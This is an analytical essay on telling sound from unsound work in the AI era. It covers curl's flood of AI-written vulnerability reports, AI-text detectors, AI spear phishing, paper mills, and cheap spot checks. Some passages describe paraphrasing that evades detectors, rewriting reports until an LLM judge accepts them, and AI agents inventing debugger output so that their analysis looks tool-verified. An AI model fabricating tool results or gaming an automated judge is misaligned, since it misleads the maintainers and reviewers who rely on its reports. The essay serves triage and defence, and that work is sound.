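Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that by early July, about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5% had proved genuine. At roughly two reports a week, that is about three genuine reports out of 54. If the true rate had still been 15%, a result this low would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the drop was probably real. Three or four people worked on each report, often for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. Even at half an hour each, they spent 30 to 40 person-hours reviewing twenty reports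 to find one real vulnerability.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports the signs by which Stenberg, speaking at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, said he recognised these reports. They were apologies in the opening line, perfect English, capitalised titles, three bullet points in every paragraph, and far too much text. Reporters often answered questions by agreeing and apologising, because they had passed the questions straight to a chatbot.

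Stenberg also had curl's form require reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had before people stopped admitting it. Spence's model would predict this, because lying on the form had no drawback, while an honest answer brought follow-up questions to test whether the reporter understood the flaw. Banning people also did little, since they could open a new account the next day.

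Curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg estimated that by then one report in 20 or 30 was real. GitHub worked poorly because, among other things, curl could not publish invalid reports there or label them as slop. As *curl security moves again* (2026) explains, the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

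In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports that were confirmed at 15–16%, about the same as before the flood of reports. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. In *The pressure*, written in May, he put the rate at more than one report a day.

The recovery in report quality did not reduce the maintainers' work. For every 100 reports in a typical month of 2025, about 5 were confirmed and 95 were not. Doubling the volume and raising the confirmation rate to 16% gives 32 confirmed and 168 not confirmed. Confirmed vulnerabilities therefore rose more than sixfold, but the maintainers also had to reject 77% more reports than when the slop was at its worst. About half of the rejected reports described real bugs, and establishing that a bug is real takes longer than establishing that a function does not exist.

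Curl received fewer reports for a time after its July pause. Stenberg's weekly emails from August 2026 record seven in the first week, far fewer than he had feared, including one confirmed vulnerability. Slop had not disappeared, and on 14 August he banned a reporter whose AI had badly misled him. By his email of 5 September, the queue was long again, mostly with reports from AISLE.

In the autumn, Stenberg wrote that slop was practically gone and that he no longer liked using the word for AI-assisted reports, because most were accurate. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025.

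### Money, platform or better models

In early 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and switched platforms twice, and the models improved, all within a few weeks. When someone on social media asked what curl had done to raise the quality of its reports, Stenberg replied as bagder (2026): "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", although the project had just removed a reward of up to $10,000.

The platform is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. Stenberg wrote in an email of 12 February 2026 that AI slop had already reached the new GitHub inbox, so the move did not stop it. If GitHub had been keeping bad reporters away, they should have come back when HackerOne did in March, but the reports instead became more numerous and better.

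The effect of ending payment is harder to separate from that of other factors. Ending it could well have deterred people who sent in chatbot output hoping for $500, and reports did fall in February. But it can't explain why more reports arrived in spring than when curl was paying, or why more of them were correct.

There are also signs that AI-assisted reports were improving while the money was still on offer. In an email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two of the six new reports that week were plainly slop. Two weeks later, he wrote that reporters almost always used AI and that one of the latest nine reports was real. Two of these 15 reports were confirmed (13%), but two weeks are too few to establish a trend.

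Other projects provide a rough control group because curl's decisions could not have affected them. Stenberg asked maintainers on Mastodon whether they saw the same pattern, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they did. He calls the poll unscientific, and those who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, if curl's bounty had been the cause, so many projects would be unlikely to have seen the same change in the same months. Money was not necessary for slop either, since a FOSDEM audience member reported a 600% increase in bad reports at a project that had never paid anyone.

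The rise in correct reports is therefore probably due mostly to better models. The fall in worthless reports may be partly due to the end of bounty payments, and a comparison with similar projects that kept their bounties could show how much.

### How much an AI-written look revealed

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI's help. At that time, a report that looked AI-written was almost certainly worthless. Out of every 100 reports in the first half of that year, about 95 were unsound and 20 were recognisable AI slop, so looking AI-written identified about 21% of the unsound reports. The share of sound reports that looked AI-written was too low to measure. Even if one of the 78 confirmed reports had looked AI-written, that share would have been 1.3%, giving a likelihood ratio of about 16. At that rate, a maintainer who deleted every report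 that looked AI-written would have lost one real vulnerability in about 300 deletions.

The absence of the flag was much less informative. Because 79% of unsound reports also passed as human work, an unflagged report had about a 6% chance of being real, compared with 5% for the whole queue.

The ratio of 16 probably overstates how much maintainers could tell from the prose alone, because they called a report slop after finding that it was nonsense. Stenberg suspected AI in many other bad reports but couldn't tell from the writing.

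By April 2026, "almost every" report involved AI, and by autumn every report did. Suppose that in April 95% of reports looked AI-written and 16% were sound. Looking AI-written would then have a likelihood ratio for unsoundness of 1.5 if the other 5% were all sound, and 0.9 if they were all unsound.

| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound reports that look AI-written | 21% | 94–100% | 100% |
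| Sound reports that look AI-written | about 1% (assumed) | 69–100% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 16 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1 |

The maintainers can still easily recognise AI writing by its length and wording, but this no longer helps them identify bad reports because people with real findings now use AI to write theirs too. A permanent ban on AI-written reports, adopted in May 2025, would have excluded almost no real findings that month, but by the following autumn it would have excluded every recent vulnerability report to curl.

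### How AI-text detectors work

Software can look for AI writing more systematically than a maintainer can. One approach, similar to Kusumegi and colleagues', compares word frequencies. If a word is four times as common in AI-written abstracts as in human ones, its appearance multiplies the odds of AI authorship by four. Three such words would multiply the odds by 64 if they occurred independently, but they are not quite independent. Longer texts provide more evidence because they contain more words.

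Another approach is to run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so highly predictable text is suspicious. Many commercial detectors instead use a classifier that learns which features distinguish human from AI-written text by training on large collections of both.

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, a likelihood ratio of about 3 for authorship. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Later detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on text that other software had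 altered to look human.

Results like these depend on the models, editing tools and detector a study includes. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a model to paraphrase AI-written passages. Paraphrasing cut the share of passages that the detector DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%. Kusumegi and colleagues also think their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's text.

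Detectors have sometimes mistaken the work of honest authors writing in a second language for AI-written text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Such detectors look for predictable words, which people with a smaller vocabulary use more often. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to about 12%, so using AI would have made these writers less likely to be flagged.

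Better detectors may have fixed that error, but correct flags can still mostly affect the same people. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that AI use raised output most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43.0% on arXiv and 89.3% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the estimates ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. People who find English laborious have a good reason to get help with it, whatever the quality of their research.

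The larger limitation remains even when the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose it catches a share t of AI-written texts and wrongly flags a share e of human ones. If a share u of unsound claims and a share w of sound ones are AI-written, then

likelihood ratio for unsoundness = [t·u + e(1 − u)] ÷ [t·w + e(1 − w)].

For a perfect detector, t is 1 and e is 0, so this reduces to u ÷ w.

| AI-written share of unsound and sound claims | Perfect detector | OpenAI's 2023 detector |
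|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 60% and 50% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 95% and 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When AI use is equally common in sound and unsound work, a better detector does not help triage. This may already be nearly true of ordinary bug reports, since Liu and colleagues found that AI-assisted reports were no less likely to be valid than others from the same project and quarter. A detector can still be useful to someone who cares about authorship itself, such as a teacher marking an essay.

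### Language errors in phishing

Banks and employers used to teach people to spot phishing emails by their spelling mistakes and odd grammar, because a real bank would presumably proofread its emails. This helped somewhat against criminals who wrote in a language they knew badly, but honest senders make mistakes too.

Some of the errors may have helped the criminals. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that fraudsters who must spend weeks corresponding with each victim lose money on people who catch on halfway. An implausible first message puts those people off and leaves the most gullible. The argument applies to advance-fee fraud, where the work comes after the reply, but not to phishers who need only one click and so have no reason to deter anybody.

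Anyone can now use a language model to remove errors from their writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

| Emails | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts for each recipient | 54% |
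| Researched and written by AI for each recipient | 54% |
| As above, with a person correcting the AI | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The gap between 12% and 54% is still too wide to be chance, but better grammar may not be the reason. The AI had searched the web for each recipient's interests and work, while the ordinary emails were not personalized. The experiment therefore shows that an automated attack can match an expert's, but not how much fluent prose contributed.

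It does show that good English is no longer a reason to trust an email. Bad English is still somewhat useful as a warning as long as some criminals write badly, but an email filter based on it would increasingly flag honest people who don't use AI.

Heiding and colleagues also had language models classify emails by their purpose. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of the phishing emails, including some that people had thought harmless, and raised few false alarms. The model classified each email by what the sender wanted the reader to do, which a phisher can't remove as easily as a spelling mistake.

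### AI models as judges of reports

A maintainer might hope for something similar with vulnerability reports. The need is plain from a figure by the company Contrast Security, which Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes on a slide. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and at half an hour each, having engineers review them would cost $128,000. (Contrast Security sells security software, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

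Besides studying reputation, Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could take over some of this reading. They told each model to act as an expert reviewer, showed it the text of a HackerOne report, and asked for a verdict of valid or invalid. They also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on 7,953 reports with known verdicts. They used the other 1,989 for testing.

| Model | Invalid reports rejected | Valid reports rejected | Likelihood ratio |
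|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 8.8% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek | 43.9% | 15.4% | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on past verdicts | 42.5% | 4.4% | 9.7 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers on 82% of the reports. Accepting every report would have produced more agreement, since 86% were valid. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models relied on surface patterns in the language. Any reader of the text alone would also have difficulty, because some reports concerned systems that the programme did not cover and others put their evidence in a screenshot or video.

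The team then tried giving GPT-5 some of what a reviewer knows. They sorted past rejections of information disclosure reports by reason. For each new report, the system searched this collection for up to three similar cases and showed them to the model, explaining why any rejected ones had failed. Another version also included the programme's list of covered systems.

| What GPT-5 saw (information disclosure only) | Invalid reports rejected | Valid reports rejected | Likelihood ratio |
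|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 29.3% | 12.8% | 2.3 |
| The report and the list of systems | 33.3% | 23.2% | 1.4 |
| The report and similar past cases | 85.6% | 10.9% | 7.9 |
| All three | 86.3% | 20.9% | 4.1 |

Giving the model past cases nearly tripled the share of invalid reports it caught, without making it reject more valid ones. Giving it the list of systems made its results worse, perhaps because the list was mostly web addresses, which contained little information about why a report might fail.

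In a queue like curl's, where 16% of reports are confirmed, filtering with plain GPT-5 at the rates in the first table would raise the share of sound reports only to 19%. The version given past cases would raise it to 54%, while wrongly rejecting about one sound report in nine. This would save a great deal of work if the rates held in such a queue, but there are reasons to expect worse results.

The collection covers one category, which makes up 9.4% of the reports. Similar cases help most when people keep making the same mistake. In the example Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the system retrieved the report that the new one cited. Looking up how reviewers treated a near-identical case is sensible, but it will not help with a flaw nobody has reported before.

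Reporters can use the same judge, and Zheng and colleagues partly intend their work to help bug hunters predict a rejection before they submit. An honest reporter might then drop a bad report, but a less scrupulous one could have a model rewrite it until the judge accepts it. The rewriting takes almost no effort and changes only the text.

A model that can also read the program has more evidence to use, and such tools have improved a lot. In an email of 17 October 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had worked through 809 potential issues from ZeroPath and AISLE and fixed about 15% of them as real problems. A year later, 91% of the reports in OSS Scanner's batch described real defects, though a batch of finished reports is not quite comparable with a raw list of possible issues.

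Newer tools have made much less progress in judging whether a defect matters for security. In June 2026 a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 June that this produced 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. OSS Scanner's verdicts on severity were not much better in November. In his October slides, Stenberg describes AI reports as polished, professional and often wrong about security, and notes that human reporters also have trouble telling which defects matter for security.

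## Traces of mass production across many documents

Paper mills and other mass producers save money by reusing text, images, data, accounts and contacts. Each reuse creates a match between two documents that readers can find only by comparing them. For example, a paper whose prose seems fine may contain photographs that also appear in someone else's paper.

The chance of noticing a match depends on how much of the output one person can search. Suppose a paper mill puts the same image in 20 papers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of going to a particular publisher. That publisher has a 61% chance of receiving at least two of them. If the mill puts the image in only five papers, the chance falls to 8%. Someone who can search every publisher's papers could find the match in either case.

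### Tortured phrases

*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) described papers that called artificial intelligence "counterfeit consciousness" and the signal-to-noise ratio "flag to clamor". Someone had apparently swapped the words in standard terms for synonyms, one at a time. Free rewriting websites produce such phrases, and their output can hide copied text from plagiarism checkers.

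A reader can spot a tortured phrase in one paper and then search for it in others. When Cabanac and colleagues searched for 30 of them in May 2021, the journal with the most matches was Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. One group of 30 papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day. These papers came from three special issues and the journal's regular pages, so a special-issue deadline could explain only some of the matching dates.

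Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* describes a tool of the same name that automatically searches 130 million publications every week and has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, reports that the list of tortured phrases has over 7,000 entries. A single match is weak evidence, because an author may have meant a phrase such as "enormous information" literally. The public results page, IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, therefore shows only papers with at least five matches or one obvious match. These are 3% of all papers with any match.

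Finding new tortured phrases still takes human work. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) uses a language model's word predictions to flag odd expressions. It found 87% of the tortured phrases, but 39% of the expressions it flagged were false positives.

Paper mills can avoid tortured phrases by using a better rewriting tool. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, had chatbots rewrite published papers and then altered the numbers, which took about two hours per paper. The three resulting manuscripts contained no tortured phrases. In a leading plagiarism checker, no single source accounted for more than 5% of the text, so none would have triggered the usual warning.

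### Reused images

Biologists use western blots, images of dark bands, to show which proteins a sample contains. *How to fight fake papers* (Wittau and Seifert, 2024) reviews a case in which journals received blots with identical backgrounds from different authors. Each blot might have seemed genuine on its own, but separate experiments do not produce the same random background specks.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, used such matches to look for batches. They collected reports of duplicated images from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and linked any two papers that shared an image. After discarding groups of fewer than 30 papers, they had 2,213 papers in 20 groups, the largest with 622. They divided these into more tightly connected clusters and measured how widely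 each was spread over time, using Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the cluster's papers that appeared in year i. A cluster spread evenly over eight years has an entropy of 3, and one split evenly between two years has an entropy of 1. Nearly all the clusters were far more concentrated in particular years, and at particular publishers, than chance would explain.

This pattern fits a paper mill that makes papers in batches and places them together. Some of the concentration may come from PubPeer volunteers, who probably check the same journal next after finding a reused image, but that would not explain why the images match. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers.

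A paper mill with an image generator can make a new blot for every paper instead of reusing old ones, which leaves no duplicates to find. Wittau and Seifert summarise a 2020 experiment in which experts could not tell AI-generated blots from real ones.

### A classifier for cancer papers

Mills also reuse the plan of a paper. Wittau and Seifert's review includes a 2017 study that found 48 very similar papers, each describing what happened when researchers suppressed one gene in human cancer cells. A mill can write another by changing only the gene and the type of cancer.

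Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, tested whether software could recognise such templates from titles and abstracts. They collected 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database had marked "paper mill", and 2,202 presumed genuine papers as controls. They used most of these to train BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. The model scores how closely each sentence resembles paper-mill text, and the average score determines whether the paper is flagged.

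The model correctly classified 91% of the 551 papers the team held back for testing. The team also tried it on papers that volunteer investigators suspected because of manipulated images, along with a new set of controls.

| Test | Paper-mill papers flagged | Controls flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 20 |
| Investigators' papers | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 100 |

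The model then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It exceeded 10% in 2022 even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal. The model flagged 36% of papers from China, 20% from Iran and 2% from the United States.

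The flagged share differs from the share of fakes, as it did with Sabel and colleagues' points rule. With the error rates in the first row of the table, a flagged share of 9.87% would mean that about 6.7% of cancer papers are fake and 59% of the flags are correct. With the error rates in the second row, about 10.4% would be fake and 92% of the flags would be correct. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the papers were fake, about 70% of the flags would be correct. All these figures assume that the controls resemble the honest papers in the other 2.6 million.

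### What the controls may have taught it

The controls were unusual papers. Scancar and colleagues wanted to keep undetected fakes out, so they chose from places where they expected few.

| Source of the training controls | Share |
|---|---|
| Random cancer papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway | 33% |
| *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, from most other countries | 33% |
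| Highly cited papers from Taiwan | 28% |
| The same four journals, from Chinese institutions | 5% |

The paper-mill papers came mostly from China, and many were about small RNA molecules or lung cancer. A model could separate the two sets partly by mill templates, and partly by the topics, the English or the modest ambitions of an ordinary Chinese laboratory. The Taiwanese papers should have made the English less useful for telling the sets apart, but highly cited papers differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

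Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this risk but find two results reassuring. The model rarely flagged controls, and 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed were from China, compared with only 47% of all papers in the tests. They reason that if the model had simply learned to flag Chinese writing, it should not have missed so many Chinese fakes.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The tests contained 6,745 papers, about half of them from mills, and very few of the controls were Chinese. Since 47% of all the papers were Chinese, roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. About 90% of the missed fakes would therefore also be Chinese even if the model missed Chinese and non-Chinese fakes at the same rate.

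The low false-alarm rate also may not hold for Chinese papers. If the 275 controls in the first test had the same mix as the training set, only about 14 were Chinese, all from elite journals. Nobody has measured how often the model flags an honest paper from a provincial Chinese hospital. If it flags 4.4% of honest Chinese papers, then 38% of all Chinese cancer papers are fake, but if it flags 30% of honest ones, only 10% are fake.

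A third test suggests that the model has learned more than nationality. Earlier studies had identified 873 cancer papers with problems such as misidentified cell lines or incorrect gene sequences. The model had no access to these details, but it flagged 72% of the papers, twice the rate for Chinese cancer papers in general. Shared topics could explain part of that difference.

Hussain, Sabel and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Fake Biomedical Papers*, tested their classifier on a harder comparison, taking fakes from the 20 journals with the most fakes and searching for controls on similar topics from the same years. Their best model, which used text plus author and journal details, reached 86% accuracy and caught 83% of the fakes. If the test set had the same proportion of fakes as the full dataset, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 12% and a likelihood ratio of about 7. Some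 of the controls may have been undetected fakes, but I expect the likelihood ratio for an editor to be closer to 7 than to 100.

Three journals are now trying out Scancar and colleagues' model on submissions. People make the final decisions, and the journals don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that mills can't use the flags to improve their templates. The number of flagged papers has fallen since peaking in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Mills may already have changed their templates, but publishers' countermeasures or delays in listing recent papers could also explain the decline.

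### Many papers from one dataset

A paper mill that analyses real public data does not need fake images. Anyone can download the results of NHANES, a large US health survey. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes large numbers of papers that link one factor in the survey to one disease, without correcting for the number of links that could have been tested.

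Maupin and colleagues listed 217 factors and 162 health outcomes, which makes 35,154 pairs, each a possible paper. If no factor had a real connection to any outcome, about 1,760 pairs would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance.

A search for NHANES papers that repeated the same pair of variables in the same population found 411, with 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. The total number of NHANES papers only doubled in that time. Six papers linked kidney disease to the same score for diet and lifestyle.

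In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 36 health datasets. They forecast each dataset's 2025 paper count from its 2014–2022 trend, and nine datasets exceeded the forecast range. Those nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. The titles had also become more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US collection of health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years. In genomics, the comparison field, no word's share rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

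An excess like this is good evidence that production has changed, but weak evidence about any one paper. Honest researchers also write faster with AI, and two teams can have the same idea. A repeated analysis isn't necessarily wrong either, since the same data should give the same answer. But readers may count six papers as six pieces of evidence, when Goldman's formula gives the last five almost no weight. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers linking low vitamin D to depression, and a fourth, more thorough analysis in which the link disappeared after adjusting for diet and access to food. The first three had 30 citations in total, and the fourth had 2.

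Some journals now automatically reject certain papers of this kind or make authors justify their use of the data, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can write the justification too.

### Co-authors with no common history

Mills that sell authorship slots bring together people who have never met. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises*, looked for the resulting pattern in publication records. Their main measure is the clustering coefficient, the share of possible links among a researcher's co-authors that exist:

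C = 2m ÷ [k(k − 1)],

where k is the number of co-authors and m is the number of pairs among them who have published together. If a researcher has 12 co-authors from one laboratory who have all written papers with one another, C is 1. If another buys places on 25 papers, each with four different strangers, k is 100, m is 150 and C is 0.03.

Porter and McIntosh selected researchers who had first published less than ten years earlier, had published more than 20 papers in a single year, and had an unusual network with no obvious senior mentor. They kept only those who were connected to one another through shared papers, which left 2,056 people for 2020–2022.

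The people this method selected were authors on 10% of papers that contained tortured phrases or cited other problematic papers, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen papers. The likelihood ratio is about 8, although the random papers were not matched by country or subject. The method also misses 90% of the suspicious papers, partly because it excludes anyone who buys only one or two papers. Some of the people it selects will be innocent, such as a young statistician who helps many unconnected teams.

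The results also suggest that a lack of foreign co-authors, one of the traits Sabel and colleagues first noticed, is not common to all fake papers. Half of the suspicious papers connected to the network had authors from several countries, compared with 8% of the other suspicious papers. Some mills probably sell a whole paper to one group, while others sell authorship places on a paper to buyers around the world.

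A language model can't easily disguise this pattern. To imitate a real research group, a mill would have to make the same customers publish together for years or pay established scientists to join them. A normal network is a signal in Spence's sense because it takes honest researchers no extra effort or money but would take a mill a great deal.

### Editors and brokers

A paper mill that can rely on a friendly editor does not need convincing papers. PLOS ONE, a large general science journal, names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could test whether some editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain. The journal has retracted about 0.25% of its papers, so an editor who accepted 100 would have 0.25 retractions on average, and five would be very unlikely by chance.

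An analysis of 18,329 PLOS ONE editors flagged 45, mostly for unusual numbers of retractions or of papers criticised on PubPeer, after adjusting for each paper's year and the number of editors tested. These 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group mostly sent their own submissions to one another.

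The 30.2% partly reflects the method, which selected editors because they had many retractions. Journals also tend to investigate related papers together. The study's lead author notes in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) that most retractions now come in batches of more than ten from one journal on one day. About 94% of the papers these editors accepted had not been retracted, so an editor's name is only a reason to check a paper.

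Brokers connect paper mills to journals. Richardson and colleagues followed one in India, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals where it guarantees publication. Scopus, a major index of journals, later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of journals overall. ARDA replaced lost journals with new ones, and its list grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, so a list of bad journals goes out of date quickly. A mismatch between an article and its journal remains easy to see, as when a journal about HIV care published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

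### Fraud in peer review

Authors can also corrupt peer review. Many journals invite authors to suggest reviewers, and some authors have listed real scientists but given email addresses that they themselves controlled. In a South Korean case that came to light in 2012, an editor became suspicious because the reviews arrived within a day. In 2014, the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from one engineering journal after discovering a ring of real and invented reviewers who had approved one another's work.

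Wittau and Seifert describe an investigation of another group, six papers in the *Journal of Community Psychology* that stood out because each paper's reviewers submitted their reports at the same time, which otherwise never happened at that journal. This could be chance for one paper, but it is hard to explain for six unless one person was writing both reports.

Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, list "review mills", which supply reviews in bulk, alongside paper mills. Investigators have recognised review mills by vague sentences that recur word for word in reviews of unrelated papers, often with a request to cite the same authors.

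Co-authorship with someone in a suspicious network is weaker evidence. Porter and McIntosh found 741 early-career researchers who had each recorded more than 250 reviews in three years, or one every four or five days. Just over half had written a paper with someone in the suspicious network. But people who publish a lot have many co-authors and receive many requests to review, which could partly explain the link. The link was also less apparent when they compared reviews with papers journal by journal.

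AI makes repeated wording in reviews harder to interpret. Publishers report a rapid rise in reviews that contain AI-written text, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). A review mill can now have a chatbot word every report differently, which removes the repeated sentences. Honest reviewers who use the same chatbot may also produce similar phrases without any contact with each other. Investigators will have to rely more on timing, email accounts and requests for citations, which a chatbot does not change.

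A paper with fake reviews may still be correct, but the reader has only the authors' word for it.

### Domains bought in bulk

Phishers also register domains in batches. Mashood and Nabeel grouped malicious domains by registrar and registration date, and counted any group of five or more as a batch. They found that 77.9% of attackers' domains belonged to batches. The largest batch had 2,168 domains, registered through the registrar Namesilo on 6 February 2026.

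The definition is too loose to prove coordination. The most common registrar, GNAME.COM, sold 147,425 of the attackers' domains. If unconnected criminals had bought those evenly over three years, they would have bought about 135 a day, and every domain would still count as part of a batch. Honest companies also buy domains in bulk, for example to protect a brand.

Similar domain names are better evidence. A batch that includes 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top probably came from one program, so if a filter catches the first, there is good reason to distrust the second. A phisher can avoid this by spreading purchases over several registrars and weeks, but that takes more work per domain, and saving work is what makes bulk buying attractive.

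### When duplicates are good news

Two people can independently find the same flaw because they are looking at the same code. If they also use the same AI tool, their vulnerability reports may match almost word for word. Duplicated photographs in scientific papers are different, because two laboratories cannot independently take the same photograph. Deleting near-identical reports as spam, as a maintainer familiar with paper mills and phishing might want to do, could therefore be a serious mistake. About a fifth of XBOW's reports to HackerOne were duplicates.

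How much a second report adds depends on how consistently the tool repeats its mistakes. Suppose a tool reports a particular real flaw in 60% of runs and a particular imaginary one in 10%. A second person's matching report then multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by 6. Starting from curl's confirmation rate of 16%, that would raise the probability to 53%. But if a misleading comment in the code causes the same false report every time, a matching report adds no evidence. Reports from different tools are more informative if the tools don't make the same mistakes.

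Either way, the maintainer needs to check the flaw only once to answer all the matching reports. It makes sense to check early, because if five strangers can find a real flaw with a tool anyone can use, an attacker can find it too.

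## Details that can be checked cheaply

A maintainer who doesn't have a day to investigate a vulnerability report may still have a minute to check one part of it. For example, if the report attributes the vulnerability to a particular function, the maintainer can search the source code for that name. Unlike reading a provenance signal, this spot check tests something the author has asserted, but it falls well short of verification because most of the claim remains untested.

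### Why failing is stronger evidence than passing

Suppose 30% of unsound reports name a function that does not exist, and 1% of sound ones do, perhaps because of a typo. Failing a check that the function exists multiplies the odds that a report is unsound by 30, while passing multiplies them by only 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or 0.71. In a queue where 16% of reports are sound, like curl's in April 2026, a report has a 0.6% chance of being sound if it fails the check and a 21% chance if it passes.

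A wrong function name is strong evidence against a report because anyone who has really found a flaw in a function has seen its name in the code. The author probably never looked, and probably guessed at the rest of the report too. A correct name is only weak evidence in the report's favor, since a person can copy one from curl's public source without understanding anything about the function.

Line numbers are a poor detail to check because they change whenever somebody edits a file. An honest reporter can easily get one wrong, and a maintainer who rejected reports for that would lose many sound ones.

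Passing several checks is better evidence than passing one. If an invented report gets each detail right 70% of the time, it has only a 17% chance of passing five checks. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and a model with access to the source code will tend to get all the names right. Spot checks therefore lose value as models gain access to the code. If only 2% of unsound reports named a missing function, failing that check would only double the odds that a report is unsound. Stenberg's October 2026 slides list several improvements in AI tools, including that they now write test cases and build reproducers, so a quick check has less to catch.

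### Dissecting a made-up curl report

In his talks, Stenberg describes a report from the early days of AI slop. It came with a proof of concept, instructions for setting up a test environment, and output from GDB, a debugger that lets programmers pause a program and inspect its memory. Stenberg said he was inexperienced then and "wasted far too much time" on it, according to LWN, a news site about Linux.

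The function blamed in the report did not exist, and the crash never happened. The GDB session was made up, including the contents of the registers (the small stores inside a processor that hold the values it is working on). Ding and colleagues describe how an AI agent can produce such a report without anyone intending to deceive. The agent may misread or invent the output of an outside tool, and its analysis then looks as though a tool has verified it.

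*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, a report about curl, contains a lot of apparent evidence. It has GDB commands, an overwritten return address, a rule for detecting the attack on a network and advice on preventing it. It also names a function, ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. A maintainer could test a report like this in the following order.

| Check | Approximate time | What a failure suggests |
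|---|---|---|
| Search for the function in the stated version of the code | 1 minute | The author never looked at the code |
| Compare the debugger output with the code, to see whether the listed functions call one another | 5 to 10 minutes | The session came from another program or from none |
| Build that version and run the proof of concept | 15 minutes to several hours | The crash does not happen |
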